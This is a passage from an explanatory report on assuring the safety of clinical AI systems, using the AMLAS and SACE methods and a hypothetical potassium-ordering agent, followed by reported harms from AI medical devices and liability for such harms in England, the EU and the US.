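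2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into measurable targets. Cancer-screening software might have a maximum rate of missed cancers, and might have to meet it with every type of X-ray machine the hospital uses.
3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain and checks that they do. In one model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the training data came from male patients, which made its accuracy for women doubtful.
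4. **Model learning.** The team trains the model, tests it during development and justifies its choices.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the finished model against each safety requirement, with data set aside for this purpose.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the larger system and tests them together.

Each stage produces one part of the safety case, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The labels on the data matter as much as the choice of patients. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for retinal images that made 30% fewer errors after its developers had three specialists resolve their disagreements about the correct answers instead of taking a majority vote.

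### SACE, for the system in its setting

A model can meet all its targets and still be dangerous in a particular hospital. The York team therefore wrote a companion method for whole autonomous systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which they updated in July 2026. The method has eight stages, which the table applies to the potassium agent.

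| Stage | What the team does | Potassium agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the system may do alone, and where | Single oral doses up to 40 mEq on adult general wards |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Finds situations in which a decision could cause harm | The patient's kidneys are failing and the agent orders a full dose |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Sets rules that prevent those scenarios | No order without a recent kidney test |
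| 4. Safety requirements | Assigns the rules to parts of the system | The ordering system must block the order, whatever the agent writes |
| 5. Design | Justifies the design against the requirements | The agent has no way to place an order except through that system |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the design itself creates | The laboratory link fails and old results look current |
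| 7. Operation outside the context | Plans for situations beyond the limits | A 15-year-old arrives on the ward, so a physician takes over |
| 8. Verification | Tests the system against its requirements | Engineers plant faults in a copy of the record system |

In Stage 2, the team compares the true situation, the system's estimate of it, and each decision the system could make. In one of the guidance's examples, an insulin pump correctly detects a rise in a patient's blood sugar but does not change the infusion rate.

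The potassium agent could fail in the same way. If a patient's level is 3.1 and the agent reads 3.1 but orders nothing, its decision is at fault. If it reads 4.1 and orders nothing, the misreading causes the same harm. A fixed rule that compares the agent's reading with the threshold would catch the bad decision but not the misreading, because 4.1 is above the threshold. The team therefore needs a separate control to catch misreadings.

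SACE covers only the work before deployment, so a hospital needs another method for monitoring the system in use.

### Sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment

The York researchers tried this approach on an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis causes low blood pressure, which doctors treat with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), but the best doses are uncertain. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) adapted a published model that had learned from past patients' records to recommend doses of both treatments. In the workflow they designed, a doctor chooses a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, then makes the final decision.

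Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant looked for hazards in vasopressor treatment by applying a list of prompts: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. They found six hazards and studied one in detail, a sudden change of dose. These drugs act within minutes, so a sharp rise or fall can cause a stroke or a dangerous heart rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation, and five of them concerned the model's design or training.

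The team then checked the records of 2,160 patients for changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between one dose and the next.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a sudden large change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The original model would have made a sudden dose change in over a third of patients. To correct this, Jia and colleagues gave the model a new input, the change from the patient's previous dose. They also added a training penalty that is zero for changes of up to 0.75 in either direction and proportional to the excess for larger changes. After retraining, the number of patients with sudden dose changes fell by 77.5%.

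Hazard analysis was useful here because clinicians had told the team where to look, which let them find a dangerous pattern of behaviour and fix it before any patient was at risk.

The safety case is less convincing on whether the result was good enough. The requirement was that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", and the team judged that the modified model met it. But the team had not defined "close" in advance, and the model still made such changes in almost three times as many patients as clinicians did. The 0.75 limit can also allow a large increase. The model chooses from five dose levels, whose typical values include 0.04 and 0.786. Going from the first to the second is a nearly 20-fold increase, but the difference is only 0.746, so it would count as acceptable and incur no penalty.

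The safety case covers only this hazard in detail. It marks the other vasopressor hazards and the whole of fluid treatment as undeveloped.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to another sepsis model, the AI Clinician, and covered more hazards than the earlier project. Experts defined four kinds of unsafe decision, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. The team retrained the model with a penalty for these decisions and counted them across 984,269 decision points. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, the original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

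That improvement is modest, and the team measured it on the data used for training. Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may also have been deliberate. For example, doctors may leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient, or keep blood pressure high after certain brain hemorrhages. Festor and colleagues did not estimate what would have happened to patients, and they left AMLAS's deployment stage for later. They call their approach necessary but not sufficient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, likewise concludes that unsupervised use would require stronger evidence than the mostly retrospective studies available.

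### A short safety case for the potassium agent

The same steps work for an agent that acts by itself, which neither sepsis model does. Suppose a hospital wants the potassium agent to place orders without prior approval. The hospital could claim that patients face no greater risk than when physicians place the same orders. The context is one software version, used on adult general wards to order single oral doses of up to 40 mEq for patients who have had a potassium test in the past four hours. The argument is that the hospital has controlled each hazard well enough. The table covers three hazards. Its limits are illustrative, and the hospital's own pharmacists and kidney specialists would have to set the actual ones.

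| Hazard | Control | Evidence needed | Signal to withdraw the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The ordering system blocks any order unless the task, blood test and order carry the same patient number | 3,000 test orders with mismatched numbers, all blocked | One order on the wrong patient's chart |
| Duplicate order | The ordering system accepts one potassium order per blood test, whoever places it | Tests with lost confirmations and with a physician ordering at the same moment | One patient who receives two doses for the same result |
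| Kidney failure | The ordering system requires a normal kidney test from the past 24 hours and normal urine output | A replay of past cases, including patients whose kidneys failed quickly | One dangerously high potassium level after an order, or too many mildly high ones |

If the ordering system blocks all 3,000 mismatched test orders, it could still plausibly let through up to 0.1% of mismatched orders in real use. If the agent mixes up patients in one order in 1,000, at most about one order in a million would reach the wrong chart (0.001 × 0.001). This estimate holds only if the test orders resemble real mix-ups. The control fails if the clinician opened the wrong chart before giving the instruction, because all three numbers would match. The nurse's and pharmacist's usual checks offer some protection against this error, but the safety case should list it as a remaining risk.

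Duplicate orders can occur even when the agent behaves sensibly. Suppose it orders 40 mEq and the ordering system accepts the order, but a network fault loses the confirmation. The agent tries again, and the patient is due to receive 80 mEq. Engineers should create this fault on purpose, since it might never occur in an ordinary test.

Kidney failure is the hardest of the three hazards to control. The usual blood marker, creatinine, can take a day or more to rise after the kidneys begin to fail, so a patient with a normal result may already be unable to clear the extra potassium. Urine output can give an earlier warning, but nurses do not measure it precisely for every patient. The hospital should therefore repeat the potassium test after each dose and watch the results across all patients.

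The hospital also has to decide how many mildly high results should lead it to withdraw the agent. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a month, and potassium ends up slightly too high after 1% of physicians' orders. An agent as safe as the physicians would cause about 10 such results a month. If the limit is 16, the hospital will withdraw an agent this safe by mistake in about 5% of months, and it will have an 84% chance of detecting a doubled rate within a month. At a limit of 20, mistaken withdrawals almost disappear, but the chance of detecting a doubled rate falls to 53%.

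Withdrawal could mean that the agent goes back to drafting orders for a physician to approve. At every hour, including overnight, someone on duty must have the authority to make that change and know how to do it.

All three controls block orders, which creates another hazard. A patient with very low potassium may get no treatment because a kidney test is 25 hours old. A complete safety case would need a fourth row for this hazard, with an alert to a nurse if a low result has not led to an order within, say, an hour. The alert should come from the laboratory system, because an agent that has misread the result would not detect the problem.

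### Where the method strains

The potassium agent is an easy case because it has one task and a formula for the dose. But it may still read notes that no designer anticipated, such as "hold K, theatre at 2", a surgeon's instruction to stop potassium before an operation. Under SACE, the team should identify the situations the system may meet as completely as possible, although the guidance states that a full list is impossible in a complex, open setting. The team can argue more securely from limits on what the agent can do. The ordering system will refuse a dose above 40 mEq, whatever a note contains. That argument covers overdoses, but not the case where the agent ignores the surgeon's instruction and orders a normal dose.

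*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, divides an agent's work into phases that can each be checked for more such hazards. A clinical agent may start from an incomplete record, make a plan that favors speed over safety, enter an unsafe order, judge its own work too confidently, or learn bad habits from local practice. The survey recommends that agents hand over uncertain cases and that plans be independently checked before any irreversible action. As prompts for finding hazards, these phases suit agents better than the five used for the sepsis model, but they don't provide evidence that any control works.

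AMLAS is mainly for models that a team trains on labeled data before use. A company that builds an agent on another firm's language model usually cannot inspect the training data or justify how the model was trained, so it cannot properly complete Stages 3 and 4. It can test the finished product, but the results apply only to the version it tested and no longer hold once the supplier changes the model.

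A well-organized safety case at least shows which tests to repeat after the supplier updates the language model. The potassium agent's blocking rules are outside the model, so the tests of those rules remain valid. But the update invalidates the estimate that the agent mixes up patients in one order in 1,000, along with the one-in-a-million figure that depends on it. Contracts can help keep the evidence current. The UK's National Commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers specify who is responsible for risk controls, according to Mondaq.

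Several agents can cause harm together even if each has a sound safety case. Suppose a heart failure agent starts a patient on spironolactone, a drug that makes the body retain potassium, just as a potassium agent orders 40 mEq of potassium. Each agent checked the record before the other's order appeared. SACE does not cover the extra risks of systems that work together. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) warns that if departments introduce agents separately, they may end up with overlapping agents, inconsistent controls and no clear owner. The hospital could have the ordering system check all new orders against one another, and add a hazard log for the agents as a group.

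The weakest safety cases rely on a clinician to notice the AI's mistakes. Suppose one order in 1,000 is wrong and the safety case assumes that nurses will cancel 90% of wrong orders. One order in 10,000 would then harm a patient. If nurses actually cancel 30%, which is closer to what some experiments on reviewers found, seven in 10,000 would. Human review can be a legitimate control, but the team should measure how well it works on the ward where the agent is used, as it would for an alarm. The preprint *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) proposes combining the methods for assuring people, ordinary software and machine learning, which hospitals usually handle separately.

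### Arguing for the answer one wants

Critics object that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. The people who write a safety case usually want to sell or use the product. They start from the claim that it is safe and collect supporting evidence until the argument looks complete. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this among several criticisms, including that writers get little guidance on how to build a good argument and that the finished document conveys uncertainty poorly.

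The York methods partly answer the complaint about guidance because they supply templates for each part of the argument. But templates do not prevent bias, and a team can complete one without asking whether its claims are true. The sepsis safety case used such an argument structure and still treated 8% as close to 3%.

A hospital can make this less likely by setting numerical limits before testing starts. It can also pay an independent reviewer to look for ways the claim might be false, and give the reviewer access to the agent as well as the documents. To test the potassium agent, the reviewer might swap the beds of two patients with the same surname, or switch off the laboratory link for an hour. Written withdrawal signals also help, because they commit the hospital in advance to changing its mind if certain results appear.

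The critics' point justifies outside scrutiny of safety cases, but not abandoning them. Jia and colleagues published their requirement alongside the patient counts, so a reader can compare 170 with 60 and reject their conclusion. A hospital that receives only a certificate or an accuracy score cannot check the conclusion in this way.

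## What harm has been reported, and who is liable?

Patients have had strokes and other serious injuries in operations where surgeons used an AI-assisted device, and manufacturers have recalled dozens of AI devices. Nobody knows how often AI causes such harm, because the records rarely show what the software did or how many patients it was used on. In England, an injured patient's simplest claim is usually against the hospital. In the EU, a directive that applies from 9 December 2026 makes it easier to claim against the software's maker.

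### Injuries in sinus surgery

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. In those three years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency later received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to a February 2026 Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

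The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people. Most allege that TruDi showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022. Donna Fernihough's suit, over an operation by the same surgeon in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. By 2024, Acclarent had paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees. Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" linking TruDi or its AI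 to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and both cases were still open in February 2026.

The reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25, but this does not show that AI made the operations more dangerous. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Publicity can prompt more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Sinus surgery can also injure an artery or cause a fluid leak without AI.

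It is also unclear which part of TruDi would have been at fault. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points. The injury reports are mostly about the instrument's position, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. To settle this, investigators would need the system's logs from each operation and the number of operations before and after the update.

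### Recalls and other failures

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. About 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, mislabeled parts of the fetus. The program's owner said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Another 16 alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event.

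Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault because the company has acknowledged a problem, though a recall may require only a software correction. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 came within a year of clearance, about twice the usual share for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

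A later study of much the same devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is less clear about validation. It followed 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 43.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about one | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
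| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, missing information about a study was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. The difference between the last two rows is much larger. Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have had more to do with the machine than with the AI. Reported problems with device use were also associated with recalls, which suggests that testing the algorithm alone would miss some dangers.

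Some of the best evidence on language models comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that reviewers judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and that 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the advice fully removed an existing risk. A later randomized trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days between care with and without the AI, and no serious adverse event that investigators attributed to the AI. The number of harmful recommendations alone would therefore have overstated the danger to patients, but without it a hospital would not have known how often its clinicians failed to catch bad advice.

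### What an incident report leaves out

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The reports go into a database called MAUDE, which the FDA designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and almost a third had no date. Two reports were classed as deaths, but in both the caller had described a death with no apparent link to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment.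 This was classed as an injury, although the company had traced the mistake to a human analyst.

These records contain little information about supervision. Suppose that at two hospitals, the potassium agent orders 40 mEq for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the patient's heart stops. At the first, a physician approved the draft with the kidney result on the screen. At the second, the agent placed the order itself at 2 a.m., and the only nurse who saw it didn't have permission to cancel it. Both cases could appear in MAUDE as an injury involving the same product, but the first hospital needs better review, while the second needs to give someone the power to stop the agent.

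A more useful report would state the software version, what information the AI had, and whether it advised or acted. It would also state who was supervising, how many other cases they were handling, when they could first have seen the error, and whether they could still have stopped it by then. Most of this is in the hospital's logs and staff rota, so the manufacturer cannot supply it alone.

Some failures are never recorded as incidents. If an agent misreads a low potassium result, orders nothing and the patient dies, staff may attribute the death to illness. A faulty probability can also be impossible to detect from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, but the device greatly overestimates how many patients have the disease.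 Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes in how and where hospitals use a device. The FDA's reporting rules usually don't cover bed assignment software.

Harm that doesn't involve AI also goes underreported. More than 95% of the adverse events documented in US medical records never reach official records, according to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, found that only two of 11 studies had planned to monitor adverse events in a structured way. None reported how often clinicians overrode the AI.

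### Who is liable in England and Wales

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026, predicts how judges would apply existing law. Courts will probably take the statement seriously because a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce, though it does not bind them.

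An AI system is not a legal person, so a patient has to sue a person or an organization. The table applies the taskforce's reasoning to the potassium agent.

| Party | When a claim could succeed | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | They fell below the standard of a responsible body of clinicians | A physician signs the draft without looking at the kidney result beside it |
| NHS trust | Its staff were negligent, or it failed in its own duty to the patient | The agent has a hidden defect and orders the wrong dose |
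| Maker of the agent | It should have known of harmful errors that clinicians would struggle to detect | The maker knows that old results can look current and does not fix it |
| Supplier of the language model | The harm came from a foreseeable use | The supplier promotes its model for ordering drugs |

The trust is often the simplest party to sue. It has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it can pay someone else to do the work but remains responsible for it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then try to recover any damages it pays from the developer, through their contract or a 1978 law on sharing liability.

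A clinician can be negligent by using a tool they do not understand or by failing to oversee its output. They could also be negligent by not using AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) cites the taskforce's example of a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumors. A claim against a clinician should fail if they reasonably relied on AI that was wrong. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* compares using AI to referring a patient to a specialist, rather than to supervising a junior doctor. On that view, a clinician would not normally be liable for the AI's mistakes.

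More autonomy shifts liability toward the companies and the hospital. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. Liability would depend largely on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have.

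Suing the maker is harder because a patient normally has to prove negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. The Act might therefore apply to an X-ray machine with built-in AI but not to a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing this gap. The MHRA may gain the power to fine makers, but the fines would not compensate patients.

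Patients must also prove that the mistake caused their injury, which is difficult when nobody can reconstruct why the software acted. Courts can partly address this problem. If a defendant failed to keep a record it should have kept, a judge can view the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the example of a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs. A hospital that deletes its agent's logs could therefore weaken its defense.

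### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which each member state implements through its own law, applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether or not the software is built into a machine. Patients have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to show that the maker was careless.

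The directive also makes those facts easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

A patient harmed by the potassium agent could sue its maker and possibly the supplier of its language model, because makers of defective components can also be liable. A maker cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect if it controlled that update. This rule suits agents because their models change often.

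Deciding what counts as a defect will be the hardest question. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but every agent makes some errors. If an agent gets the dose wrong in one of every 10,000 orders and physicians in one of every 1,000, its maker could argue that the agent is safer than physicians. An injured patient could reply that a basic check would have stopped the order that caused the injury. Courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules.

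The directive gives patients little help if the fault lies in supervision. If a non-defective product harms a patient because the hospital gave one physician far too many drafts to check, the patient's claim is against the hospital under ordinary national law.

### The US position

State law mostly governs medical malpractice in the United States. A patient can sue a clinician for failing to meet the standard of care. Depending on the state, they can also sue a hospital for its employees' negligence or for its own, such as buying an unsuitable system. Patients can bring product liability claims against manufacturers, but courts have disagreed about whether software by itself is a product.

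FDA review sometimes protects the manufacturer from liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval, the strictest route, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a family's claims over a heart device because federal law overrode them, but allowed the family to amend the complaint. Nearly all AI devices have come to market through the 510(k) route, which generally gives manufacturers much less protection.

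Autonomy could weaken another defense. In most states, the maker of a prescription device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the physician, who is expected to pass the warning on. If an agent treats a patient with no physician involved, the maker may have to warn the patient directly.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

US juries decide many of the malpractice cases that go to trial, so researchers have tested how jurors might react to AI. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports percentages from the experiment in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

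| What participants learned about the AI | Held the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

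This gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong. If half of an AI's alarms were false, a radiologist who accepted every alarm would send as many healthy patients as sick ones for more tests. The healthy patients rarely sue, so fear of liability pushes radiologists toward overtreatment.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a second experiment, in which 282 participants considered a similar case of a missed brain bleed. They were less inclined to blame a radiologist who had read the scan alone and then again with the AI's result than one who had read it only after the AI had flagged it. Reading the scan alone first may also reduce automation bias, so it could protect both patient and doctor, but it requires a second reading.

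The experiments measured reactions to short written cases, but real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many claims settle before trial. The results also apply poorly to England, where judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. In both experiments the AI only gave advice, so neither tested how jurors would treat a doctor responsible for supervising an agent that acted on its own.

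### The "moral crumple zone"

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming this person protects the system and its maker. A physician who nominally supervises hundreds of AI decisions a day could easily be in this position.

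The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, also warns that doctors could become a "liability sink" unless the law changes, according to WireByte's *AI in healthcare UK warns of liability for doctor errors*. Legal advice may add to their workload. The law firm Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who use chatbots record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. If each record took one minute, a physician with 60 drafts would spend an hour writing records, in addition to the time spent checking doses.

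The main reply is that naming a responsible person keeps accountability clear. If a hospital, an agent's maker and a model supplier can all blame one another, an injured patient may wait years to learn who is responsible. A physician named as responsible for a decision can explain it, and has a personal reason to refuse a tool that seems unsafe. Brown and Yamoah objected to unreviewed diagnoses partly because nobody is clearly accountable for them.

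That reply is persuasive only if the named person can prevent the harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research concluding that a clinician who is present must also understand the output, have time to think about it, and have the authority and a real opportunity to intervene. Holding the nurse responsible for the 2 a.m. potassium order, which she could not cancel, would punish her without making future patients safer.

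Legal liability does not always fall on the clinician. Fernihough sued Acclarent and several manufacturers. In England, a patient can claim against the trust without proving that any particular doctor was careless. Utah promised not to discipline physicians merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals. A doctor can still face a professional investigation or lose patients' confidence after a hospital has paid compensation.

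A hospital can name someone to answer the patient's questions without blaming that person for everything the agent does. Before the agent starts work, the hospital could write down how many cases each supervisor will handle, how long a check takes and which of the agent's actions the supervisor may stop. If a supervisor then misses an error while handling three times the agreed number of cases, the document is evidence about the hospital's staffing as well as the supervisor's care.
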